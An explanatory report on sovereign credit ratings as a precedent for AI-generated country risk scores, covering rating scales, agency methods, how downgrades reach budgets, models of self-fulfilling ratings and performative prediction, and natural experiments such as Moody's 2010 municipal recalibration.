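# Sovereign credit ratings as a precedent for external scores that discipline state policy

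## What a sovereign credit rating is and how it reaches a government's budget

A sovereign credit rating is a letter grade that a private rating agency gives a national government for its ability and willingness to repay its debt on time. Agencies have graded companies since the nineteenth century, but ratings of developing countries' governments became prominent only in the 1990s, when those governments started selling bonds to international investors. By 2021, more than 150 jurisdictions had a rating from at least one of the large agencies, according to *Credit Rating Agencies and Sovereign Debt*, a policy note from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

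A sovereign credit rating affects how much a government pays to borrow, and higher interest payments leave less money for the rest of its budget. Ratings are therefore a well-documented case of an outside score that may discipline a state, and a precedent for what AI-generated country risk scores could do.

### The scale

The Standard and Poor's (S&P) scale runs from AAA, for an extremely strong capacity to pay, down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC and CC to D, for default. Plus and minus signs split each rating from AA to CCC into three steps, called notches, so a move from A to A- is a one-notch cut. Fitch uses nearly the same letters. Moody's uses Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on, with the numbers 1 to 3 in place of the signs. The most important dividing line is between BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) and BB+ (Ba1). S&P's parent company, S&P Global, calls ratings of BBB- and above investment grade and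 those of BB+ and below speculative grade, which traders call junk.

A grade ranks governments by how safe the agency thinks they are as borrowers. UN DESA points out that agencies attach no probability of default to a grade, so a BBB- government is a safer borrower than a BB+ one in the agency's opinion, but the grades don't show by how much. S&P Global Ratings' *How We Rate Sovereigns* (2019) explains that its grades cover only debts to commercial lenders, not debts to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or other governments, though those debts can still affect the grade. S&P grades a government's foreign-currency debt and own-currency debt separately. The own-currency grade can be higher, usually by no more than one notch, because a government can issue its own currency. S&P makes no such allowance for members of a monetary union.

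Agencies also publish an outlook, which signals where a rating may go next. An S&P outlook covers up to two years for investment-grade borrowers and up to one year for the rest (S&P Global Ratings, 2025). When an event such as a referendum requires a quicker decision, S&P can put the rating on a list called CreditWatch, normally for no more than 90 days. Neither signal is binding, so S&P can cut a rating that has a stable outlook or let a negative outlook lapse without a cut.

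### Who issues ratings and who pays

S&P, Moody's and Fitch issue most of the world's ratings. They took about 92% of rating agencies' revenue in the European Union, and S&P alone took half, according to *CRA Market Share Calculation 2025* (2025), a yearly count by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. At the end of 2023, the three held 94% of all outstanding ratings from agencies registered with the US securities regulator (SEC, 2025). Their share of ratings on government securities was about 99%, though this category includes a vast number of bonds from American states and towns. Their one sizeable rival in Europe is Scope, a German agency. In ESMA's data on ratings issued inside the EU, Scope covers 40% of sovereign and public-sector securities, nearly twice the share of Fitch or Moody's.

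Until the 1970s, investors paid for access to ratings. Agencies then began to charge the borrower instead, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. This lets anyone see the grade, but an agency may lose a large client by downgrading it. UN DESA warns that more competition might not help, since agencies that compete for clients have more reason to please them. Agencies also rate some governments that haven't hired them, so a downgrade does not always put a fee at risk.

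### Scorecard and committee

S&P's analysts score a government from 1 (strongest) to 6 (weakest) on its institutions, economy, external accounts, public finances and monetary policy. They average the institutional and economic scores into one number, and the external, fiscal and monetary scores into another. A grid converts the pair into an "indicative" grade, and the final foreign-currency rating normally lands within one notch of it. In S&P's example, a government with averages of 2.0 and 4.8 gets BBB- from the grid, but its final rating might be BBB if changing a single score would lift the grid's result to BBB+. Extreme debt, very weak external liquidity or the risk of a sudden shock can move the rating by more than one notch.

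One notch of discretion sounds like fine tuning. For a government whose indicative grade is BB+, it decides whether the country is investment grade.

Moody's works in a similar way. The scorecard in its sovereign methodology, Moody's (2022), produces a range of grades before the agency assigns one. At all three agencies, a committee makes the final decision. *The Methodologies of the Big Three Credit Rating Agencies*, a guide from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), concludes that the agencies mostly weigh the same facts under different headings and usually reach the same result.

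Judgement enters well before the committee meets, when people choose the variables and their weights and score a country's institutions. UN DESA regards this discretionary part as the main thing an agency adds, because a government's accounts don't show its willingness to pay. A government can stop paying while it still has money, and its creditors can seize very little. NatureFinance's *Getting institutional assessments right* (2026) is more critical, and argues that the governance scores are opaque, carry disproportionate weight and often rest on surveys of perceptions that nobody designed to predict default. Some of what looks like an agency's independent opinion also comes from other organisations. In allAfrica's *What Gabon's Rating Downgrade Tells Us* (2026), the analyst Daniel Cash notes that Fitch took its score for Gabon's rule of law and institutions from the World Bank's governance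 indicators.

### Why grades move slowly

A sovereign rating may stay the same for years while bond prices change by the minute, largely because agencies design ratings to last. According to UN DESA, a long-term rating should hold for three to five years for a speculative-grade borrower and up to ten for an investment-grade one, although the forecasts behind it seldom reach beyond three. To rate that far ahead, agencies have to ignore a good deal of news. S&P's criteria let the final rating stay a notch away from the indicative grade when analysts expect a change to reverse, such as when imports for a big investment project temporarily weaken the external accounts.

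Users of ratings also have reason to want stability. An investor whose rules tie purchases to a grade must trade when the grade changes, and a cut reversed six months later would make that investor pay trading costs twice. UN DESA suggests that ratings could also calm markets if they stay stable while prices swing. However, the agencies do not promise that ratings will stay the same. S&P Global Ratings wrote in *Top 10 Investor Questions on Our Ratings Process* (2020), published during the wave of COVID-19 pandemic downgrades, that ratings "aren't designed to be static".

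### What ratings are good for

An insurer that wants to hold the bonds of forty governments cannot easily send analysts to every country. Ratings give it a summary of each government's creditworthiness on a common scale, at almost no cost. Large investors also do their own research, and S&P Global describes ratings as one of several inputs to investment decisions. For a small fund, or for a small country that few investors follow, the rating may be most of the information available.

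Ratings also help prudent governments convince investors that they are prudent. A finance minister's promise of restraint is more credible when it is backed by a firm that has refused the same grade to other countries, and governments with a short record in the bond market gain the most from this backing. Sometimes an agency announces the reward in advance. During the pandemic, Fitch said that, all else equal, it would raise Bulgaria's rating by two notches between the country's admission to ERM II, the exchange-rate arrangement that precedes euro membership, and its adoption of the euro. This helped a government already committed to the euro, but it also meant that changing course would forgo the promised upgrade.

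### Routes from the grade to the budget

Some effects of a rating are automatic, because a law, contract or fund rule requires a particular action at a given grade. Others depend on how people choose to respond to the grade.

Investors use their own judgment to price bonds. A buyer who thinks a bond is riskier asks for more interest, and the extra over a safe benchmark bond is the spread, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). *Sovereign Ratings and Risk Pricing, Agency Divergences in the European Union* (Afonso, Alves and colleagues, 2026) uses data on EU members from 1995 to 2024 to estimate the rating that each country's economic facts would predict, then separates that from the agency's deviation above or below it. In the euro area, an improvement of one notch in either component was associated with a spread over German bonds about 50 basis points lower. Investors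 thus seem to care about the agency's opinion as well as the facts behind it, although agencies and investors may both have noticed something that the model left out. UN DESA also cautions that several studies show market prices moving first and ratings following.

A fund's mandate is a contract between the owners of the money and the people who manage it. Many mandates allow only investment-grade bonds. If a bond is downgraded below that grade, some of these mandates require the manager to sell it, often within a grace period, while others only forbid new purchases. Index rules leave fund managers less discretion. A market index is a published list of securities that funds copy or measure themselves against, and some bond indices include only investment-grade governments. When a country loses that grade, the index provider removes it at the next scheduled revision, and the funds that copy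 the index sell its bonds.

Bank capital rules are the clearest case of credit ratings being written into regulation. American regulators led the way. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank supervisor, forbade banks to own bonds rated below investment grade (Carrier Management, 2013). In 1975 the SEC began using agencies' ratings in setting how much capital securities dealers must hold (Congressional Research Service, 2024). US law has since turned against such rules, but the international standard for banks keeps them as an option. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach*, in force since January 2023, gives each government bond a risk weight, and banks must hold capital in proportion to it.

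| Grade at S&P | Equivalent at Moody's | Risk weight on the government's debt |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA- | Aaa to Aa3 | 0% |
| A+ to A- | A1 to A3 | 20% |
| BBB+ to BBB- | Baa1 to Baa3 | 50% |
| BB+ to B- | Ba1 to B3 | 100% |
| Below B- | Below B3 | 150% |
| No rating | No rating | 100% |

The weights move in jumps, which critics call cliff effects. A cut from BBB- to BB+ doubles the capital a bank needs to hold against a government's debt, but further cuts down to B- don't change the requirement. The standard normally obliges banks to check ratings against their own analysis, but it exempts government debt, so capital requirements depend more directly on ratings for states than for companies. Supervisors may also let banks replace credit ratings with country risk scores from export credit agencies, which insure exporters against non-payment abroad.

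National authorities may, however, set a lower weight on debt that their own government issues in its own currency, so the grades matter most for governments that borrow in a foreign currency. EU regulation sets the weight at 0% for member states' debt in their domestic currency, and the EBA, the EU's banking authority, has explained that this provision overrides the table of grades. When S&P Global Ratings (2025) cut France to A+ in October 2025, the grade moved into the 20% band, but the weight on French bonds in euros stayed at zero for banks in the EU.

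Central banks lend to commercial banks against collateral, and many accept a bond only if its rating meets a minimum. The European Central Bank lowered its general minimum to BBB- in 2008. Commercial banks will pay less for a bond that falls below the minimum because they can no longer borrow against it at the central bank. This rule is also hard-wiring, but the central bank wrote it and can suspend it, as the European Central Bank did for Greek government bonds in 2010.

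A government's rating also affects the ratings of firms in its territory. Under the sovereign ceiling, agencies rate banks and companies no higher than their government. Moody's *Impact of Sovereign Credit Quality on Issuer Ratings* (2026) now treats this as a strong presumption with exceptions. Most domestic borrowers are rated at or below their government, because the state can tax the whole economy and the same recessions hit both. A company can be rated higher if it shows that it could withstand the government's troubles, or if it has a strong foreign parent to help it. State-owned firms rarely are, and Moody's considers a gap of more than two notches highly unlikely. A separate country ceiling limits the ratings of even the strongest borrowers, again with a few exceptions. No law imposes these limits, and Moody's calls its approach "principles-based and not formulaic", but a change in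 the government's rating can affect companies within days. After the French cut, S&P took rating actions on the state railway SNCF and on the holding company of the electricity grid. Upgrades can also follow, as S&P Global Ratings (2025) reported for three issuers in Uzbekistan after their government rose to BB in November 2025. The ceiling affects the budget indirectly, when more expensive credit slows investment and tax receipts, or when a state company needs help.

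The last channel is political embarrassment, which governments are entirely free to ignore. Opposition politicians can cite a downgrade without having to explain the deficit. UN DESA writes that rated countries often come under pressure to keep budgets tight to avoid a downgrade, sometimes tighter than their economies warrant. It also reports that fear of a downgrade kept some countries from taking the debt relief that the G20 group of large economies offered during the pandemic. The pressure can be public, as it was in Gabon, whose government widened the deficit in 2026 while negotiating with the IMF. Fitch warned that the larger deficit would complicate the talks, and Moody's left the rating at Caa2 but lowered the outlook to negative.

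### A cut from BBB- to BB+

Ardonia, an invented country, borrows in dollars as well as in its own currency. Its rating outlook has been negative for a year. One Friday evening, all three agencies cut its rating from BBB- to BB+. Real agencies seldom move together, and many rules use the middle or best of several grades, which delays the effects of a downgrade.

Investors began pricing in the downgrade months ago, because the rating's outlook signalled that it was possible. Newspapers report the downgrade immediately, and on Monday the spread widens again, perhaps by less than the headlines suggest. The capital rule also takes effect at once. Under the standardised approach, with the basic requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets, a foreign bank that holds $200 million of Ardonia's dollar bonds needed $8 million of capital against them on Friday and now needs $16 million. Ardonia's own banks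 hold mostly bonds in the national currency, for which their supervisor has set a risk weight of zero, so their capital requirement on those bonds does not change. But because of the sovereign ceiling, the agencies cut the two largest banks to BB+ within days, and foreign banks that lend to them for longer than three months face the same increase in risk weight, from 50% to 100%.

At the end of the month Ardonia drops out of the investment-grade index, and the funds that track the index sell Ardonia's bonds. Managers with stricter mandates sell over the following weeks or months, at prices that the index funds' sales have already pushed down. Investors who specialise in junk bonds buy, but they want more interest.

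Higher interest rates affect the budget slowly, because existing bonds keep their old rates. Suppose Ardonia has to sell $6 billion of new bonds this year and pays half a percentage point more, roughly the euro-area figure for a one-notch downgrade. The extra cost in the first full year is $30 million. It grows each year as more old debt falls due, and how far it can compound depends on debt arithmetic. The finance minister may respond to the downgrade sooner, by announcing a spending cut in the autumn budget, long before most of the extra interest is due.

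If the agencies cut Ardonia again the following year, from BB+ to BB, the cut would trigger hardly any of the automatic rules. The risk weight is already 100%, the index has dropped the country, and the funds that had to sell have sold.

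## Models of self-fulfilling scores and costly departure

The downgrade cost Ardonia $30 million in its first full year. Whether a cost like that stays small or ends in default depends on how much the country owes, how fast its economy grows and how much its government can save. Some countries can pay their debts with a high grade but not with a low one, so either grade would turn out to be right.

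### Debt arithmetic

A government's primary surplus is its revenue minus its spending, leaving out interest. To keep its debt from growing faster than the economy, it needs a primary surplus, as a share of GDP, of

d(r − g) / (1 + g)

where d is debt as a share of GDP, r is the average interest rate on the debt and g is the growth rate of GDP, with inflation included in both rates. The formula comes from one year's accounts. Interest multiplies the debt by 1 + r while growth multiplies GDP by 1 + g, so without a surplus the debt ratio would move from d to d(1 + r)/(1 + g). The surplus has to cover the difference.

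Suppose Ardonia's debt is $48 billion, equal to 100% of its GDP, and GDP grows by 4% a year. At an interest rate of 4%, the government needs no primary surplus to keep debt at that share of GDP. At 6%, it needs a surplus of about 1.9% of GDP, or roughly $920 million a year. If the most it can sustain is 1.5%, because voters won't accept more or the tax office can't collect more, then Ardonia is solvent at 4% and insolvent at 6%. A high rating that brings the lower rate therefore turns out to be correct, and so does a low rating that brings the higher one. The two-point gap between the rates is large, equivalent to about four notches at the half point per notch that Afonso and colleagues found in the euro area.

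The grade determines solvency only for governments whose largest sustainable primary surplus is between 0 and 1.9% of GDP, and most governments are outside that range. A government that can sustain a surplus of 3% is solvent at either interest rate, and one that can't balance its primary budget is insolvent at both. The range is narrower when debt is lower. With debt at 50% of GDP, its upper end is just under 1%.

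The damage builds over years. If Ardonia refinances an eighth of its debt each year, $6 billion, the two extra points cost it $120 million in the first year, or 0.25% of GDP. Ignoring new borrowing, the average interest rate then rises by a quarter of a point a year and only in the seventh year passes 5.56%, the highest rate that a surplus of 1.5% can support. This gives the government time to win back its grade, or to find the missing 0.4% of GDP and so prove the low grade wrong. But creditors can make the same calculation. If they expect insolvency in year seven, some will refuse to lend in year two, and a government that relies on three-month bills could run out of money within weeks.

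### Two accurate grades for one borrower

In an equilibrium, nobody would gain by acting differently, given what everyone else does. Ardonia has two equilibria, one at each interest rate. Calvo's 1988 model of debt crises also had multiple equilibria, with self-fulfilling investor expectations. Manso added a rating agency in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (2011).

The borrower in the model is a firm. Its income fluctuates at random, and it pays more interest when its rating falls. Its shareholders decide how low income must fall before they stop paying its debt. The rating agency tries only to match each grade to the firm's true probability of default over a fixed period. If the agency grades more strictly, the firm pays more interest and its shareholders stop paying sooner. Default becomes more likely, which makes the stricter grades accurate.

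Manso proves that such a game always has a "soft" equilibrium, with high grades and few defaults, and a "tough" one, with low grades and many defaults, although in some cases the two are the same. In the main numerical example, bankruptcy destroys a fifth of the firm's assets, and the present value of expected bankruptcy losses is about 10% of asset value under the tough agency and close to zero under the soft one. The business is identical in both cases and both agencies are accurate, so a good forecasting record can't show that an agency has picked the less harmful policy.

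The rating does no harm in this model if the firm pays the same interest whatever its grade, and there is then only one equilibrium. There is also only one when the firm's income has no tendency to return to a normal level, even if interest depends on the rating, so feedback alone doesn't guarantee more than one equilibrium. Governments are exposed to the feedback even though most of their bonds pay fixed interest, because each new bond carries the rate that goes with the current grade. Manso treats short-term debt as rating-linked for this reason. Long-dated debt protects a government more the more slowly it falls due.

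How an agency is paid and how it tests borrowers help determine which equilibrium a borrower gets. An agency that collects a small fee for as long as the borrower survives has a reason to choose the soft equilibrium, and Manso offers this as a partial defence of the issuer-pays arrangement. Stress tests can have the opposite effect, because an agency that downgrades a firm for being unable to survive a downgrade may cause a default that accurate grading did not require. S&P recognised this circularity in 2001, after the energy company Enron collapsed, and wrote that "to lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". It later accepted that its ratings could reflect such risks.

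Competition also matters, and its effect depends on which rating contracts use when two agencies disagree. If interest depends on the lower rating, only the tough equilibrium survives, because either agency can make the other's grades inaccurate by being stricter. If interest depends on the higher rating, only the soft equilibrium survives. Manso cites a hand check of 50 loan contracts with rating clauses, in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

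A small piece of bad news can also eliminate the soft equilibrium. The borrower's rating then drops several notches, or the borrower defaults at once, even though the agency's ratings are accurate throughout. A sudden multi-notch downgrade is therefore weak evidence that the agency made a mistake, and statistical tests are needed to determine whether agencies downgraded too far in past crises.

Manso acknowledges that the case for soft ratings is limited because bankruptcy is the only waste in the model. If shareholders' investment decisions could also improve or ruin the business, a tough agency might do more good than a soft one. That objection is stronger for governments, whose policies affect their ability to repay.

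### Creditors who watch one another

A government that needs to renew short-term loans faces a faster version of the problem. *Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2016) models it with many creditors, each of whom can take the money now or renew the loan for a larger payment later. The government can draw on some reserves or other credit. If these cover the withdrawals, it survives and pays everyone who renewed; otherwise it defaults and those creditors get nothing. The government is safe if it has enough reserves to repay everyone and certain to default if it has none. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how many creditors leave.

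A creditor renews its loan only if repayment is likely enough. When the later payment is worth 1.25 in today's money and leaving pays 1, repayment must be at least 80% likely. This threshold rises when creditors need cash urgently, because they then value later payments less. Each creditor has a rough private estimate of the government's reserves. The agency has its own estimate and publishes a good or bad rating. It aims only to protect its record, so it wants repayment after a good rating and default after a bad one.

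Holden and colleagues find that the agency's effect is procyclical, making default more likely when the risk is already high and less likely when it is low. When cash is tight, the creditors still willing to renew are those with optimistic private estimates. A good rating adds little to what they already believe, but a bad one leads some of them to leave. An agency that wants to be right will therefore issue more bad ratings, since they help cause the defaults they predict. When cash is plentiful, the same reasoning favours good ratings. These results do not depend on bias, irrationality or the borrower paying the agency.

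The ratings have no effect when the agency's information is poor compared with the creditors' and cash is neither tight nor plentiful. For example, if the agency's margin of error is 1.2 times a creditor's, ratings change nothing as long as the required probability of repayment is between 40% and 60%. If the margin is twice a creditor's, ratings never change anything. However, an agency that knows the reserves almost exactly can decide the outcome for any government in the middle range. The model then has many equilibria again, so better data would not necessarily make a score less self-fulfilling.

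Holden and colleagues argue that ordering agencies to rate more leniently in a crisis would probably fail, because creditors would discount the good ratings. Their model has only two grades and a single round of lending. It also simplifies how creditors update their beliefs, though the researchers expect the main result to hold without that simplification.

Jorge (2012), in *Endogenous Credit Ratings*, lets the agency learn from market prices as well, and finds that the danger is concentrated near default. In that range, creditors give public information more weight than its accuracy deserves because each knows the others have seen it. A small error by the agency can then cause a large downgrade. It can also push a government into default even though it could have paid if its creditors had kept lending. Jorge argues for suspending rules based on ratings during such episodes, and for modest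 official loans, which can be enough to stop a run by creditors.

Some laboratory evidence supports this mechanism. In *Credit Ratings and Investments*, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2023) had participants play investment games with and without a rating agency. Ratings strongly affected where participants invested. When investment affected the borrower's prospects, ratings worked mainly by changing participants' beliefs about other investors, and less by changing their beliefs about the borrower. A laboratory game differs greatly from a bond market, but it lets researchers isolate beliefs that they can't infer from market prices.

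### Ratings that prevent a bad outcome

Boot and Milbourn's *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (2002), a working paper that became a journal article by Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits, argues that if ratings can coordinate investors on a bad equilibrium, they can also coordinate them on a good one. In the model, a firm borrows and then chooses between a safe project and a risky one, and investors can't see the choice. If they expect the firm to choose the risky project, they charge more, and the higher repayment makes that project the firm's best option.

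In an invented example, a firm borrows 100 and can choose a safe project that returns 195 for certain or a risky one that returns 240 half the time and nothing otherwise. Investors who expect the firm to choose the safe project ask for 100 back. The firm then keeps 95 from the safe project or an average of 70 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe one. Investors who expect the firm to choose the risky project ask for 200, because they will be paid only half the time. The safe project can't cover that, so the firm chooses the risky one. The firm's choice switches at a repayment of 150, where both projects leave it with 45 on average.

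In the model, funds whose mandates allow only highly rated bonds price such bonds as safe. If these funds supply more than half the money in this example, the average repayment falls below 150 and the firm plays safe whatever the other investors believe. The other investors can work this out, so they charge the low rate too. Boot and Milbourn prove that such a critical share exists whenever the market contains enough good firms. If it contains too many bad ones, good firms gamble regardless of what investors expect, and the rating can't prevent it.

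While a rating is on watch, the agency asks what management plans to do and strikes a deal with the borrower. Boot and Milbourn give the example of Moody's allowing the telecoms companies KPN and France Telecom 12 to 18 months to reduce their debts. The borrower keeps its promise because the restricted funds would otherwise leave. The arrangement can break down when investors' beliefs differ too widely, which tends to happen in uncertain times, when the arrangement would be most valuable.

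This is the most favourable account of ratings as discipline, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the safe project is the better one and that the agency knows it. That may be realistic for a finance minister choosing between default and a balanced budget. It is much less obvious for a government that wants to borrow for flood defences or schools, where the policy that protects the rating could differ from the one that serves the country. If they do differ, the same deal would hold the government to the worse choice.

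A lenient score can also make the economy less efficient. Goldstein and Huang (2020), in *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments*, model an agency that inflates its ratings but still gives creditors some information. More firms get high ratings and cheap credit, and some weak firms use that credit to make risky investments in the hope of surviving.

### Performative prediction

In the models of Manso and of Holden and colleagues, rating agencies take their own influence into account. A machine-learning model normally doesn't account for its influence unless its developers design it to. They fit it to data, deploy it, and then refit it to new data that its predictions have changed.

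As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any forecast that carried authority. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that some forecast would still come true as long as the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast. If the outcome is plotted against the forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the curve must cross the diagonal where the two are equal. It can cross more than once, so more than one forecast can come true, as with Ardonia's two interest rates.

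Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. Their opening example is a bank that judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if it has the smallest possible average error on the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. They call it performatively optimal if no other model, put into use in its place, would have a smaller average error on the data that resulted.

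They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can be restated as two groups of borrowers. Suppose that without any scores 70% of the risky group would default and 30% of the safe group. These rates are far too high for real loans, but they keep the sums simple. Suppose also that a prediction pushes the actual default rate further from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between the predicted rate and 50%. A lender who predicts 70% for the risky group will then see 74% default. After retraining on that figure, the lender will see 74.8%, and with further retraining the rate settles at 75%. The prediction is then exactly right, but the scores themselves caused five percentage points of the defaults.

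The optimal model in this example predicts a default rate of 83%, although only 77% then default. Its average squared error is still lower, about 0.183 against 0.188, because pushing the two groups apart makes individual outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A stable model can therefore predict poorly compared with the alternatives. "Optimal" here refers only to the forecaster's error, so even the best forecaster can be bad for the borrowers it scores.

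Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which a high prediction causes a low outcome and a low prediction causes a high one, so the retrained model swings between the two forever. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the model's influence on the data is weak enough, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best fit, and β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the error. Under a further condition on the error measure, stable and optimal models are close together when the influence is very small.

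Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which the only stable model is the worst one available, by as large a margin as one likes. When ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, retraining reliably leads to that model. Its developers would see no sign of trouble, because it would keep fitting fresh data better than any alternative. They could discover a better model only by deploying it and seeing how the world responded.

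Research and practice both still tend towards stable models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey, explains that researchers often use stability as a proxy for optimality because stability is easier to find and certify. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continually updated models also ends up stable. Methods for finding optimal models remain relatively scarce, according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026).

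The most reassuring result comes from *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), which assumes that each outcome is partly a true signal, independent of the model, and partly feedback from the last prediction. If the feedback is half the prediction, the stable score is twice the signal, so it exaggerates the differences between borrowers but ranks them correctly. When feedback is so strong that plain retraining would diverge, a penalty on extreme predictions makes it converge, and the result still points in the signal's direction.

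But the correct ranking depends on every borrower having the same feedback. Hardt's formula divides each borrower's signal by one minus its feedback. A country with a true risk of 2 and feedback of 0.6 would end up with a score of 5, while one with a true risk of 3 and feedback of 0.2 would end up with 3.75. The safer country would look riskier, perhaps only because it refinances its debt more often. Hardt also shows that developers can measure the feedback from two rounds of retraining and correct for it, but only if nothing else changes between the rounds, which is rarely true of national economies.

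### Four conditions for lock-in

These models explain how a score can hold one government to a policy. A government departs when it adopts a policy that the score penalises. Under lock-in, many governments follow the score because each would lose too much by departing alone, even if many would gain by departing together. Lock-in requires four conditions.

1. The governments face a shared score. Their lenders all use it, or use several that agree, as AI models with correlated errors would. Otherwise a government could borrow from lenders who follow a different one.
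2. A government that departs alone pays more than the departure is worth to it.
3. The cost falls when others depart too, by enough to make the departure worthwhile.
4. There is no effective appeal. A government can't get its score corrected by showing that its policy is sound, or can't do so before the cost forces it to give up.

The third condition separates lock-in from ordinary discipline. If a policy makes default more likely, it does so however many governments adopt it. A government with unaffordable pension promises is just as risky when nine others have made them too. The cost of departure falls as more governments depart only if part of it comes from being unusual. For example, a bond fund can easily drop one country but not most of its market, and a model trained on few examples of a policy may misjudge it. The cost could even rise as more governments depart, if investors took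 a wave of departures as the start of a general crisis.

An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions interact. Departure is worth 1 to each government and carries a penalty of 2.5(1 − s), where s is the share of governments departing.

| Share departing (s) | Penalty | Net gain from departing |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 20% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 40% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0 |
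| 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.0 |

A government gains from departing only if s, the share of governments that depart, exceeds 0.6. In a group of twenty, twelve departing together would neither gain nor lose, and thirteen would gain. A group of ten would break up, because each member would lose 0.25 and each one that returned would raise the penalty on the rest. Either no government departs or all twenty do, and all twenty prefer the second outcome. The threshold resembles the critical share in Boot and Milbourn's model, although in that model investors, rather than governments, have to coordinate.

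Retraining the model wouldn't correct the penalty, because while no government departs, the new data contain no departures that could show the penalty is too high. A government that departed first and kept paying its debts would supply that evidence, but it would bear nearly the whole penalty of 2.5 in the meantime. If a lone government could appeal, and had a 70% chance of persuading the scorer to waive the penalty, its expected penalty would fall to 0.75 and it could depart without waiting for the others.

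## Natural experiments on what a rating changes by itself

The penalties in these models are assumptions, and real ones are hard to measure because agencies mostly downgrade governments that are already in trouble. *The Ghost of a Rating Downgrade*, a World Bank paper by Hanusch, Hassan and colleagues (2016), describes the case of Latvia. S&P cut the country below investment grade in the first quarter of 2009, and Fitch followed in the second. Over the next two quarters, the spread on the government's short-term bills rose by 640 basis points. But the economy was also shrinking fast, the budget deficit grew from 3.2% of GDP in 2008 to 7% in 2009, and net government debt doubled. Lenders would have charged more even if no agency had rated Latvia, so we can't tell from the spread alone how much of the rise came from the two cuts.

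Economists can't assign ratings to governments at random and measure the effect on interest rates, so they look for natural experiments, in which a rating changes for a reason unrelated to the government's finances.

### Moody's changes its scale

Until 2010 Moody's graded American states, cities and school districts on a separate municipal scale, which measured how close a borrower was to needing a rescue from a higher level of government. Its global scale, for companies and national governments, measured the losses lenders could expect. American municipalities very rarely default, so a city with an A on the municipal scale was a safer borrower than a company with an A on the global one. In March 2010 Moody's (2010) announced that it would move about 70,000 municipal ratings to the global scale over four weeks that spring. It asked investors not to treat the changes as upgrades, since its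 opinion of the borrowers had not changed.

The size of the change depended on the old grade and the type of bond. A city's general obligation bonds, which are backed by its power to tax, rose three notches from Baa1, two from A1 and one from Aa2, while those rated Aaa did not change. Most hospital and housing bonds kept their grades because Moody's had already aligned them with the global scale. Cities already under review for a real upgrade or downgrade stayed under review, so the recalibration did not reflect new information about credit quality.

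*The Economic Effects of Public Financing* (Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira, 2017) uses this event to study how a better rating affects a local economy. It compares places whose ratings rose with places whose ratings did not, before and after the change, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if borrowing costs fell by 100 basis points in upgraded places and by 60 in the others, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 40 basis points. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the recession or federal policy, cancels out.

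The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved together. An earlier draft, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015), gives two reasons to think they would have. Jobs and incomes had followed similar paths in both groups for two years, and S&P, which had only one scale, did not raise its own grades more for the upgraded places than for the rest.

According to the draft, upgraded places increased their bond issues by about 22% more than other places over three years, and the yields on their new bonds fell about 40 basis points more. Local government employment grew about 6% more in the year of the change, and private employment about 3% more. The new private jobs were mainly in shops, restaurants, health and education, which depend on local spending, while manufacturing gained none. By the published version's estimates, each extra dollar of local government spending raised local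 income by $1.90, and each job cost $20,000 a year.

Lower interest costs can explain only a small part of this. A saving of 40 basis points on a $10 million bond is $40,000 a year, enough for two jobs at that price. The extra jobs came mainly from extra borrowing, and Adelino and colleagues conclude that the upgrades let the cities borrow more. The $1.90 therefore measures the effect of the spending. The direct effect of the higher rating was that governments no more creditworthy than before borrowed more, at lower interest rates, and spent the money.

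Researchers disagree about why investors responded. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018), in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, conclude that ratings matter to investors even apart from the regulations that refer to them. A later article, *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?*, points out that Moody's had discussed the plan since 2002 and published the conversion formula before applying it. For most bonds, the new grade gave investors little information they couldn't have worked out in advance, so the article attributes the price changes to a fixation on the letter grades themselves. If so, the recalibration is weaker evidence that ratings inform investors, but stronger evidence that a published score can change prices without providing new information.

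Gillette, Samuels and Zhou (2021) found in *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure* that upgraded municipalities also significantly reduced their disclosure. Investors may have demanded less information after an upgrade, which would leave them even more dependent on the rating.

### Voters reward an upgrade nobody earned

The recalibration also affected elections. In *Do Credit Rating Agencies Influence Elections?*, Cunha, Ferreira and Silva (2022) compared neighbouring counties with different shares of upgraded local governments. A 10% increase in that share raised the vote share of the governor's party by 0.7 percentage points. More people voted in upgraded counties, and fewer candidates ran.

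Part of the effect came through the local economy, since upgraded places could spend more or tax less. Part also seems to have come from people taking the grade as a mark of competence. The effect was larger where more people searched for news about credit ratings, and in states with more local newspapers.

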